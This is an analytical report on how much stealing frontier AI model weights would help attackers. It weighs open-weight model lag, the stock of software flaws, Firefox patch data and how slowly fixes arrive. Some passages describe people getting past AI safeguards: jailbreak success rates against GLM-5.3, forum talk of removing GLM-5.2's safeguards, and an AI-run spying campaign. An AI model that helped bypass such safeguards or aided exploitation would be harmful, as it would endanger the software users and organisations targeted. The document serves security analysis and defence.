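These limits make it unlikely that later thieves would always do as well as the first. An example shows what would have to be true for them to do so. Suppose that software contains 1,000 flaws when the first capable model appears, and that each generation of models can find half of the flaws that the previous one could not. Before the next generation arrives, defenders fix every flaw the current one can find and keep such flaws out of new code. The table shows how many additional flaws each generation can find.

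| Model generation | If programmers write 100 more flaws between generations | If the number ever written doubles between generations |
|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 500 |
| Second | 275 | 500 |
| Third | 150 | 500 |
| Fourth | About 81 | 500 |

In the middle column, each window is a little over half the size of the last. The windows stay the same size only if the total number of flaws ever written doubles with every generation. A surge of careless AI-written code might cause that for a few generations, but scanning and safer languages would work against it. Recurring windows that get smaller are therefore more plausible than an advantage that never shrinks.

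A smaller window can still be valuable, because flaws tend to be worth more when they are harder to find. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024, after prices had risen for years as vendors made their products harder to attack. A spy agency might prefer a few flaws that nobody else can find to 500 that many criminals could also find.

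On this view, a thief has to keep stealing new models. A copy of the second-generation model would find 275 flaws if the thief used it before defenders did, but almost none of the 150 that become findable with the third generation. A state that expected this would value lasting access to a developer's network, or the training methods needed to build later models itself, more than any single set of weights. Developers would have to protect every new model most carefully before its release. RAND's strongest defences could still protect later models even if they came too late for the first window.

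## The case that theft adds little

A thief has less reason to copy a model's weights if an equally good model will soon be free to download. On this view, the value of a theft depends on how much better the stolen model is than the best one the thief could otherwise use, and it lasts only until that alternative catches up. The alternative might be an open-weight model, a public model that the thief misuses, an imitation trained on another model's answers or, for a state, a model from its own developers.

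### How far open-weight models trail

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) matches each open-weight model with an older closed model that did about equally well, then counts the months between their releases. Its main test was 70 short tasks, each on a single skill such as reverse engineering, with five attempts per task. The costs per task in the table are based on the developers' advertised prices and cover only tasks that both models solved every time.

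| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Months behind | Cost per task, open and closed | Cost of a 100-million-token run, open and closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | $6.12 and $15.17 | $46 and $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | $0.28 and $12.50 | $1.19 and $85 |

The lag was longer on AISI's simulated networks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, got about as far through The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking. AISI gives these results less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may just lose track of a long task. AISI's overall estimate of the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

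AISI cautioned that this didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Later that month, a test of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, suggested that doing so might be difficult. AISI ran the test with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a wide gap in exploit development between Kimi K3 and the top American models. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

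ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, such as reproducing a crash. An attacker can't do much with an exploit that stops halfway, so the scores understate the practical difference between Kimi K3 and the leading American models. To take over a target, an attacker needs to run their own commands on it. Kimi K3 didn't get that far with any of the 41 flaws, while the American models did so with 20 on average. In July, a thief with one of the American models would therefore have had an ability that Kimi K3 almost entirely lacked.

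Kimi K3 did better at moving through a network. In The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average.

The exploit gap seems to have narrowed quickly. In September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's next open-weight model could build complete exploits without help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the research group Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about exploits. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

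Epoch AI estimates a slightly longer lag than AISI does. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that GLM-5.3 is about as good at hacking as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at only four months. Open-weight models may take longer to catch up at hacking because developers put less effort into it, or because it depends on skills that are harder to imitate.

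The newest measurement dates from 8 December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's latest model with one that Anthropic released in June, on three new simulated networks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the counts:

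| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: small company with basic protections, attacker starts inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced: attacker starts outside with no login | 1 of 10 | None; step 21 of 23 at best |
| Zero Energy: hardened company | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With so few attempts, the two models could still differ modestly. AISI also did not test exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been weakest. But on these networks, someone who stole Mythos 5 in December would have gained little over someone who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of the tasks and cost about $42 in computing per successful run.

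Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried to make the model less useful to attackers by cutting hacking data before it released the weights. AISI still concluded that the hacking ability of June's best closed models is now openly available.

### Misusing a public model

An attacker can also sign up for a closed model and try to bypass its safeguards. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks, so a capable closed model may be on sale long before a capable open one exists. Some models' safeguards are harder to bypass than others. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

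More determined attackers have had some success. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, notes that in late 2025 Anthropic described the first large spying campaign run almost entirely by AI. Anthropic could see what the attackers were doing because they used Claude through its own service. A thief with a private copy would not have left the company a record of its use.

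An open-weight model offers the same privacy without a theft. Its users can run it on their own machines, and CAISI notes that they can then get around its safeguards, however robust. By June, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could do this with GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Privacy is therefore a reason to steal a model only while open-weight models are clearly worse.

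### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, takes longer than misuse but gives the copier a model to keep. The copier needs a reasonably good model to start from and the computing power to train it.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, usually produces a model that is best at whatever those answers covered. If the stronger model refuses to write exploits, the copier collects plenty of good programming but few good exploits, and the copy may program well but be poor at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. The scores fit that explanation, but they would also fit a shortage of training on exploits, and they can't show on their own whether Moonshot copied anyone's model.

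If the explanation is right, safeguards on a public model protect against direct misuse and also help keep dangerous skills out of imitations of the model. They can't keep these skills out entirely, because a model that has learned to read code closely and reason about it has most of what it needs to find flaws. A copier could also add the missing skill separately by training the imitation on exercises where a computer can check whether an exploit works.

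Distillation works only if the copier can query the model. While Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to chosen partners, an outsider would have needed a partner's account to collect its answers. If a developer hasn't released a model to anyone, no outsider can query it.

### A state's own models

States are the thieves most able to steal a well-protected model, and some have strong AI developers of their own. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers whose open-weight systems are formidable at programming, reasoning and working as agents.

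A government may be able to get models from its country's developers while they are still in testing. Its lag behind the American companies would then be a few months shorter than the one AISI measures, and it might also get a version with skills that the developer removed before release. China may already be using such systems in operations. Booz Allen mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors had, by mid-August, used autonomous hacking tools against several government bodies in an Asian country.

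A state without a leading AI industry has no such shortcut and would depend on open-weight models. The same theft is therefore worth more to that state than to China, but the state is also less likely to have hackers who could carry it out.

### Working out the gain

The example of 1,000 flaws can show how much the lag is worth. In that example, ordinary searching finds undiscovered flaws at a rate of 10% a year, and the stolen model makes searching 20 times as fast. Suppose the next best model makes it only *j* times as fast, and that *S* flaws are open when the theft happens. If nobody fixes or adds any flaws during a lag of *L* years, the thief's extra findings by the end of it are:

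gain = S × (e^(−0.1jL) − e^(−2L))

The first term in the brackets is the share of flaws that the next best model would have missed by then, and the second is the share that the stolen model misses. The table uses both ends of AISI's range for the lag.

| What the attacker would otherwise have used | Gain over 4 months, 1,000 flaws open | Gain over 7 months, 1,000 flaws open | Gain over 7 months, 50 flaws open |
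|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 454 | 632 | 32 |
| A 5-fold model | 333 | 436 | 22 |
| A 10-fold model | 203 | 247 | 12 |
| A 15-fold model | 93 | 105 | 5 |
| An equally good model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker who already has a 10-fold model gains less than half as much from the theft as one who has none, but would still find about 200 extra flaws in four months when the stock is large. Once defenders have reduced the stock to 50, the same theft yields about a dozen at most. Good alternatives therefore make every theft less valuable, but an early theft is still worth more than a late one.

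Extending the lag makes little difference in the 10-fold row. The thief runs short of new flaws to find while the other attacker keeps finding them, so the lead peaks at 250 after about eight months and then shrinks. It reaches over 80% of that peak in the first four months.

When the lag ends, the attacker who waited gets an equally good model and starts to catch up. If nobody fixed anything for another year, the thief's lead would shrink from 247 flaws to about 33. The thief mainly gains the chance to use flaws earlier, before others find them or defenders fix them.

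Lambert, who writes about open models, made a similar point about Mythos Preview in October. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes his earlier argument that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights in April. He thought there would have been more incidents, but that the leak would have looked more like an acceleration of existing trends than a sudden jump in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level and, after more than a month, little seemed to have changed.

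He then became nervous about the claim after a run of serious flaw disclosures, and conceded that "fine" may have been the wrong word for what is coming. He also pointed out that a hacker using the Firefox exploits that GLM-5.3 built would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

Lambert's argument applies less well to a secret theft. When someone publishes weights, defenders can also download them and know that attackers have them. A secret theft gives the model to one attacker without warning anyone. That attacker could read a great many secrets even if the world remained more or less fine.

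Nobody has measured the speed-up factors that the calculation depends on. A score of 76% on ExploitBench doesn't mean that a model finds flaws 2.4 times as fast as one that scores 32%, since ExploitBench gives the model the flaw at the start. So we can't tell which row of the table describes any real pair of models.

### What a thief needs besides the weights

Computing power is the most obvious requirement. Withers (2025) argues in *Tipping the Scales*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, that the best AI results increasingly depend on running models for longer, which costs more. Withers thinks this favours attackers, because defenders may be unable to afford the best models for everything they own, while an attacker can concentrate on a small part of it. If a thorough search cost $10,000 per program, a company that relies on 1,000 programs would need $10 million to search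 them all, but an attacker could search five for $50,000.

This advantage is smaller for a thief who wants to exploit a temporary glut of flaws. To find hundreds of flaws before defenders fix them, the thief must search widely and quickly, which pushes computing costs towards a defender's. A state could afford this but might still lack the chips, particularly under export controls. Withers recommends stricter enforcement of those controls and better security at AI developers. The measures reinforce each other, because a shortage of chips limits how much a thief can do with stolen weights before they go out of date.

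Tools can matter as much as the model. Booz Allen argues for assessing the whole system: the model, the software that runs it, the tools it can use and how much it may do alone. Someone who copies only the weights gets only the model. A criminal group that has spent a year building good software around an open-weight model might do better with it, at least initially, than with a stronger stolen model that it has to learn to run. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models in July, and says it probably underestimated them slightly as a result.

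The third limit is the human labor that attacks require, though AI is weakening it. Withers wrote in 2025 that sophisticated attacks took months of planning and thousands of hours of work. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects a few hackers to manage teams of AI agents through every stage of a break-in. Saxe argues that no single task holds back most criminal hacking, so a private model that helps moderately with every task could change it deeply. If so, a stolen model that is much better at finding flaws but only a little better at everything else may add less than its test scores suggest.

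A thief also risks alerting defenders. In the example of 1,000 flaws, about 880 would still be open after seven months. If news of a theft led maintainers to double their repairs immediately, about 710 would be open. That is a worthwhile improvement, but most of the flaws would remain, and few vendors could speed up that quickly. Other responses would probably hurt the thief more, since likely victims would look for intruders and the developer could use the same model to search their software for flaws.

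### When exclusive access matters

How much a theft adds depends on who else has the same ability. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) separates how capable AI becomes from how tightly access to it is controlled, and distinguishes three degrees of control: controlled access, limited control, and proliferated models.

Stealing the model adds the most when only defenders have it, because the thief becomes the only attacker with it (the top row of the table above). When access is less tightly controlled, some attackers already get part of the ability by misusing public models or imitating them, so theft adds less (the middle rows). Once anyone can download a model with the same ability, theft adds nothing.

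Exclusive access also keeps the thief's discoveries usable for longer. Suppose each rival attacker with an equally good model has a 10% chance in a year of finding a given flaw and exposing it by using it carelessly. With one rival, the flaw has a 90% chance of staying unexposed for the year. The chance falls to 35% with ten rivals and to less than 1% with fifty. An intelligence agency that wants quiet, lasting access would therefore lose a lot when an equally good open-weight model appears, even if its own copy works as well as before. A criminal who wants to extort money this week would lose little.

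A thief also cannot be sure of remaining the only one with the stolen model. Lohn notes that criminal groups sometimes include moonlighting state hackers, and model weights are easy to copy. A model stolen by a careful agency could still spread without the agency intending it.

In December 2026, all three of Lohn's degrees of control exist at once, for different levels of ability. Anyone can download a model about as good at attacking AISI's test networks as Mythos 5. OpenAI sells its Astra models with restrictions on advanced hacking. Developers also have models they haven't released to anyone, including those that found the cryptographic weaknesses announced on 5 December.

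These differences limit the argument that theft adds little. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed all 12 of its attempts on Zero Energy, where AISI reports that two Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Kimi, a thief's next best option, would have been close to useless against a company that well defended, with no human team responding. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models during 2027. Until then, a thief could get into this kind of target with a stolen closed model but not with an open-weight one.

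AISI also measures the lag from a closed model's public release, but the model exists before then. If a developer tests a model internally for three months and open-weight models take another five to match it, a thief who copies it when testing starts has it for eight months before an open-weight model catches up. OpenAI was tightening protection of Astra's weights in August, before the release. Four months later, someone who had copied them in August would still have had a model that could do what the best open-weight model in AISI's tests could not.

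## Is the stock of flaws shrinking?

The case for a window and the competing views lead to different predictions about how many flaws remain in software now in use, a number nobody can count. How much someone would gain by stealing a model late depends largely on whether that number is falling.

Researchers have tried to use the flaws people find to estimate how many remain. If separate searches keep turning up the same flaws, there are probably few others, and if a program yields fewer flaws each year, it may have few left. Both inferences depend on how hard people were looking, which the records rarely show.

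### Counting by overlap

Statisticians call Geer's frog-counting method capture-recapture. Applied to software, it gives:

total = first team's flaws × second team's flaws ÷ flaws found by both

If two teams working independently find 200 and 150 flaws, with 30 in common, the program has about 1,000. Together the teams have found 320 of them, so about 680 remain hidden. If they had 120 in common, the total would be about 250, and about 20 would remain hidden.

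Easy flaws can throw the estimate off badly. Suppose a program really has 1,000 flaws, of which 100 are easy and 900 are hard.

| | Flaws | Chance that a team finds each one | Found by each team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 90% | 90 | 81 |
| Hard | 900 | 5% | 45 | About 2 |
| All | 1,000 | | 135 | About 83 |

The formula gives 135 × 135 ÷ 83, or about 220 flaws. The teams have found about 187 different ones between them, so they would conclude that just over 30 remain, when the true number is about 813. A third search of the same quality would find about 41 more, which exceeds the estimated remainder. A thief with a model that finds hard flaws easily would find far more than that.

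Other mistakes push the estimate up. Teams that divide the code between them, or use very different methods, will have little overlap in their findings even if few flaws remain. If the maintainers fix the first team's flaws before the second team starts, there can be no overlap.

A rediscovery rate is the same overlap, expressed as a share of one party's finds. If a second party finds 150 flaws, including 15% of the first party's, the estimated total is 150 ÷ 0.15, or 1,000. If a better model lets the second party find 300 flaws, including 30% of the first party's, the rediscovery rate doubles but the estimate is still 1,000. So Anthropic's report that rediscovery is increasing as models improve doesn't show that the stock is shrinking, because stronger searching would produce the same increase.

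### How often people found the same flaw

The best public figures on rediscovery come from before AI models could do this work. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined flaws in four software projects, mostly of high or critical severity, and found that at least two different parties had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome (195 of 1,798 flaws), 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android (77 of 352). It was only 3.4% for the encryption library OpenSSL, but that rests on two flaws out of 57.

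These rates are well above the earlier estimates that Herr and colleagues reviewed, such as just under 8% for Microsoft products and 4.6% for Chrome. All of them except OpenSSL's are also at least twice the 3% to 5% that Axelrod and Iliev cited in 2014.

Herr and colleagues corrected the first version of their paper, published three months earlier. Google's automated testing system had filed many of the Chrome duplicates, and some people had reported the same flaw twice. Removing both kinds of duplicate cut the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. Anyone who measures rediscovery among AI models will face the same problem, since two runs of one model are hardly independent.

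Their method probably still undercounts rediscoveries. Once a flaw is public, nobody has much reason to report it again, so the records include only rediscoveries made before disclosure. For Chrome and Android, over 60% of those came within a month of the first report.

A hoarder of zero-days cares instead about how long a flaw stays secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. About a quarter would last no more than 1.5 years, and another quarter would last more than 9.5 years.

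The RAND figure is lower partly because the study counted a flaw as rediscovered only if it became public. If a foreign intelligence agency found the same flaw and kept quiet, RAND still counted it as secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that critics of hoarding worry most about this case. Ablon (2017) said in a talk on the study, *Zero Days Thousands Of Nights*, that the ideal would be to compare several private collections with each other, and that the results apply only to similar data.

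Both studies found that most flaws had a single known discoverer. We would expect this if people had searched only a small part of a large stock, as Chauvin argues they had. The studies describe the situation when the models arrived, but not how quickly it has changed since.

### Do flaws get harder to find?

The other approach is to follow one program for years and see whether the flow of new findings slows. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper first presented in 2004, began from the same assumption as the example of 1,000 flaws, that findings are proportional to the number left. If nobody adds any, the expected findings per month at age *t* are:

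findings = N × b × e^(−bt)

If searching uses up the flaws, the rate at which new ones are found should fall. If that rate stays flat, either the stock is too large for the searching to reduce it noticeably, or people are searching harder as flaws get scarcer.

Rescorla used a public US database of flaws to follow four products, each with between 39 and 111 recorded flaws: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a statistically significant decline in the rate at which flaws were found. Rescorla then grouped flaws from many products by the year they entered the code, and only one of the four years examined, 1999, showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data, which exaggerates any decline, gave a half-life of a few years. (The paper gives about two and a half years in one place and three and a half in another, and the fitted curve works out at 2.8.) Rescorla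 concluded that finding and publishing flaws might not be worth the effort.

The data are weak evidence, as Rescorla partly acknowledged. They include so few flaws per product that a real decline could easily go unnoticed. The database also often omitted older versions that a flaw affected, and it contained no measure of how hard people had searched. Rescorla guessed that people rediscover a few obvious flaws while a large remainder hardly shrinks, which fits the table of easy and hard flaws above.

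Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), repeated the exercise with better data on OpenBSD, whose developers had long prioritized security. They traced each flaw through the project's version history to find when it had entered the code. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 flaws, of which 87 had been in the code since the start of the study. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline.

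Even so, people took at least 2.6 years to report half of the old flaws. Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had reported 67.6% of them by the end of the study, which would leave about 42 unreported. That estimate comes from the only one of seven statistical models that fitted the data acceptably. They also counted groups of related flaws as one, which they say may have made the decline look steeper. The flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD in 2026 was 27 years old, so it was probably in the code, unreported, for most of the study.

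In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD series to 2020 and added Firefox, collecting 263 OpenBSD flaws and 1,630 Firefox flaws. In both programs, the number of flaws per line of inherited code generally fell from one release to the next. New code showed no such improvement, and some releases introduced many flaws. These results support both the depletion of flaws in old code and their replenishment through new code.

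Some of the improvement is probably an illusion. As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, a recent release always looks cleaner than it is because people haven't had time to find its flaws. Their Firefox data cover only nine years, so they could not include flaws as old as the 15- and 20-year-old ones that Mozilla described in May 2026. Estimates of how long flaws survive are based only on flaws that have been found, so they leave out the longest-lived ones.

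None of these studies could separate the number of flaws from the effort spent looking for them. If twice as many people search a program that has half as many flaws, the number of reports stays the same. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 Mozilla flaw reports and found that the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Changes in the number of fixes may therefore partly reflect changes in staffing. More people searched OpenSSL after the Heartbleed flaw drew attention to it in 2014, and its developers found and fixed 91 flaws by the end of 2016, although the library hadn't suddenly become worse.

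### What the models have found in common

Capture-recapture would be much easier with AI models than with people. Someone could give two models the same version of a program and the same computing budget, and compare the flaws they find. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a large program.

The closest evidence comes from dnsmasq, a small program that many home routers use. OpenAI said that its Codex Security tool had independently identified the faulty patterns behind four of six flaws that the maintainers later fixed. That two-thirds overlap is several times what Herr and colleagues found among people. But it is based on only six flaws in one program, and we can't estimate how many remain without knowing how many the tool found in total.

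Press reports said that Claude Mythos had found 479 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University said in a talk that his students had tried to match this with older GPT models, according to the security news site WeLiveSecurity (2026). The students first found about 300 flaws. They found about 600 after organising the models' work in a similar way to the Mythos search, and about 1,000 after also teaching the models the characteristics of known flaws. This was more than they could write up and report.

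The account doesn't say how many flaws were found by both Mythos and the students, and the estimate of how many the kernel had depends on that number. If they searched the same version independently and all their findings were valid, an overlap of 400 would imply about 1,200 flaws in total, while an overlap of 50 would imply about 9,600. Defenders would be close to clearing out the flaws such models can find in the first case, but would have barely started in the second.

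The students more than tripled their findings without a newer generation of model, mostly by changing how they used the models they had. A rise or fall in the number of flaws found may therefore reflect how thoroughly people searched rather than a change in the software.

### Firefox after April

Firefox is the best current test, because Mozilla searched it early with a strong model, fixes what it finds and publishes the results. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Mozilla's monthly chart of security fixes, which shows 258 fixes in all of 2025, between 17 and 31 a month, and 423 in April 2026 alone.

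Mozilla's chart ends there. Its security advisories continue, but they instead list CVE identifiers, the standard public numbers for known flaws, and until recently Mozilla put all the memory errors its own staff had found in a release under a single number. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025111145* (2025), a bulletin on one release, lists 16 flaws for November 2025. The site's later bulletins list 13 for December, 41 for 21 April 2026 and 42 for 16 June. *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) gives a figure of 167 for Firefox 159, released on 27 October.

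| | Fixes in the month, by Mozilla's own count | Flaws listed for one main release |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 21.5 | – |
| November 2025 | 19 | 16 |
| December 2025 | 20 | 13 |
| January 2026 | 25 | – |
| February | 61 | – |
| March | 76 | – |
| April | 423 | 41 |
| June | – | 42 |
| October (Firefox 159) | – | 167, under the new numbering |

The right-hand column alone is not sound evidence that Firefox's flaws quadrupled between June and October, nor is the drop from April's 423 to October's 167 sound evidence that they fell by 60%.

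Mozilla's numbering accounts for much of the apparent rise. In late 2025 the two columns were close, because Mozilla's staff found few flaws and grouping them made little difference. In April, the main release fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, but its bulletin had only 41 entries. June's 42 entries could cover just as many flaws. By October, Mozilla had stopped grouping flaws, and *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (Mozilla, 2026) announces a separate entry for each one. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla expects the rules for CVE numbers to change. It also warns that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, because vendors don't have to number the flaws they find themselves.

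The release schedule accounts for much of the apparent fall. Firefox used to have a main release every four weeks, but the cycle has been faster since September. Mozilla's index of advisories shows main releases on 13 and 27 October and on 10 and 24 November, so Firefox 159 contains about two weeks' worth of fixes. At that pace, a thirty-day month would bring about 358 fixes, 15% below April and more than 16 times the average for 2025.

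One release is too little evidence of even a 15% fall. April's total was probably inflated by a backlog, since Mozilla fixed in a single release flaws that Mythos Preview had found over some weeks. October's may be too low, because it leaves out the smaller updates between main releases and any flaws that Mozilla didn't number. The safest reading is that Mozilla was still fixing flaws about as fast in October as in its record month, and certainly much faster than at the old rate.

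On its face, this counts against rapid depletion. If one thorough search with Mythos Preview had found most of the flaws, the numbers should have fallen sharply by the autumn. But heise online's *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April as in the previous two* reports that in May Mozilla's team was concentrating on specific parts of the code and assumed that more flaws were hidden elsewhere. So Mozilla could have found most of the flaws in the parts it had searched, while October's flaws came from the parts it hadn't.

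The models available to search for flaws also improved between April and October, as Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger ones. The Firefox 158 advisory credits at least six high-severity flaws, most of them in the JavaScript engine, to Amy Burnett of OpenAI. A model probably found them, though the advisory doesn't state this. They would support the view that each generation of models finds flaws that earlier ones missed, but only if a newer model found them in code that Mythos Preview had already searched, rather than in code that nobody had searched properly or that was written since the spring. The advisories don't give the code's age or whether anyone had searched it before.

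Whichever explanation is right, a thief with a current model would still have had new flaws to find in Firefox in October, six months after Mozilla's record month, even though Firefox is one of the most heavily searched programs in the world. The 167 flaws were presumably present in the version people were using the day before the fix. Many would have been of little use alone, and Willison notes that Firefox's other layers of defence blocked many of the attacks that Mozilla's system attempted.

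### Other heavily searched software

Chrome was also still yielding many flaws. Arghire reports that a single late-October update fixed 52, four of them critical. Herr and colleagues counted 1,798 high-severity and critical flaws in about eight years of Chrome's main releases, or about 19 a month. The 52 include less serious flaws, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but neither suggests that Chrome is running out of flaws.

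Microsoft's monthly patches rose even more sharply. WeLiveSecurity reports 169 flaws in April 2026, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July. Only 208 of the June flaws were in Microsoft's own products, but that is still a large increase on May. The rise came later than Firefox's. Patch counts seem to be peaking at different times for different programs, as one would expect if defenders are working through software one product at a time.

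There is little evidence for software as a whole. *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a social-media estimate from around the start of November that 3% of all critical flaws ever recorded had come to light in the previous month. Schneier agrees with the general impression, but the post gives no method, and changes like Mozilla's would raise such a count even if no more flaws were found.

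A surge of this kind is compatible with every view in dispute. In the example of 1,000 flaws, a 20-fold model finds the most flaws in its first month, which is also when it uses up the stock fastest. We should therefore expect high counts in the first year whether the case for a window or Mozilla's optimism is right. High counts become evidence of an endless supply only if they continue after people have repeatedly searched the same code with the same tools.

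### The series that would settle it

To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to search the same program every month with the same model, supporting software and computing budget, counting only valid flaws that nobody had reported before. The tester would then use the version history to sort the flaws by the age of the code, as Ozment and Schechter did. Every few months, the tester would also run a newer model on the same old code with an equal budget.

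The competing views predict different results:

| If this is true | Old code, same model | New code, same model | Old code, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders are using up the flaws | Findings fall steeply | Findings fall, because developers scan code before release | Few new findings |
| Programmers replace the flaws | Findings fall steeply | Findings hold steady or rise | Few new findings |
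| Each model reaches deeper flaws | Findings fall steeply | Either | Findings jump |
| The stock is too large to dent | Findings hardly fall | Findings hardly fall | Findings stay high |

A year of such data could be enough to tell a small stock of flaws from a large one. In the example of 1,000 flaws, the defenders' model finds about 154 in its first month but only about 28 in the same month a year later. If the program had 100,000 flaws and the model began at the same pace, it would still find about 152 in that later month.

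A model that defenders have already used for a year will find little in old code under any of the first three views, so what someone gains by stealing it that late depends mostly on the two right-hand columns.

Mozilla is well placed to run the test. According to heise online, its search system lets it swap one model for another without changing anything else. Firefox's version history records when each line of code changed. Mozilla would also have to publish the searches that found nothing, because a list of fixes leaves them out.

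## How long fixes take to reach running systems

Once someone has found a flaw, it stays usable until the vendor releases a fix and the owner of the machine installs it. Before the release, an attacker has to find the flaw independently, which a stolen model makes much easier. Afterwards, the fix reveals the flaw, and even a free model such as GLM-5.3 can sometimes build an exploit from it. A slow vendor therefore prolongs an advantage that few attackers have. If the owner is slow to install the fix, the machine stays open to almost any competent attacker, even one without a stolen model.

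### From report to fix

The most detailed public record of vendors' delays comes from Anthropic's search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026 the search had produced 23,019 candidate flaws, of which Mythos Preview rated 6,202 high or critical. Anthropic published the status of those serious flaws.

| Stage, high and critical flaws only | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
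| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The 530 reports include 175 that Anthropic sent without checking them. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws, and nobody had yet checked 4,450 of the candidates. Maintainers therefore had not heard of most of the serious candidates and could do nothing about them.

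Anthropic offered three explanations for the small number of fixes. The reports were recent enough that maintainers still had time under the 90-day deadline. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for the fix and probably misses some. The maintainers were also already overloaded when the reports arrived.

Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only patches maintainers had finished. The programme was still new, so those were bound to be the quick ones, and the typical flaw may take much longer.

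As of the same day, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, according to totals quoted in a mailing-list post hosted by Openwall (2026). Together, the two sets of figures imply that maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws but only about 2% of the rest (22 of 1,066). The low overall repair rate is less alarming if maintainers are fixing the worst flaws first.

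By November there had been enough time to test the explanation that the reports were simply too recent.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

The share fixed doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix tripled. Between those dates, maintainers received about 640 new reports a month and fixed about 97. At that pace, they would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 even if Anthropic sent them no more reports.

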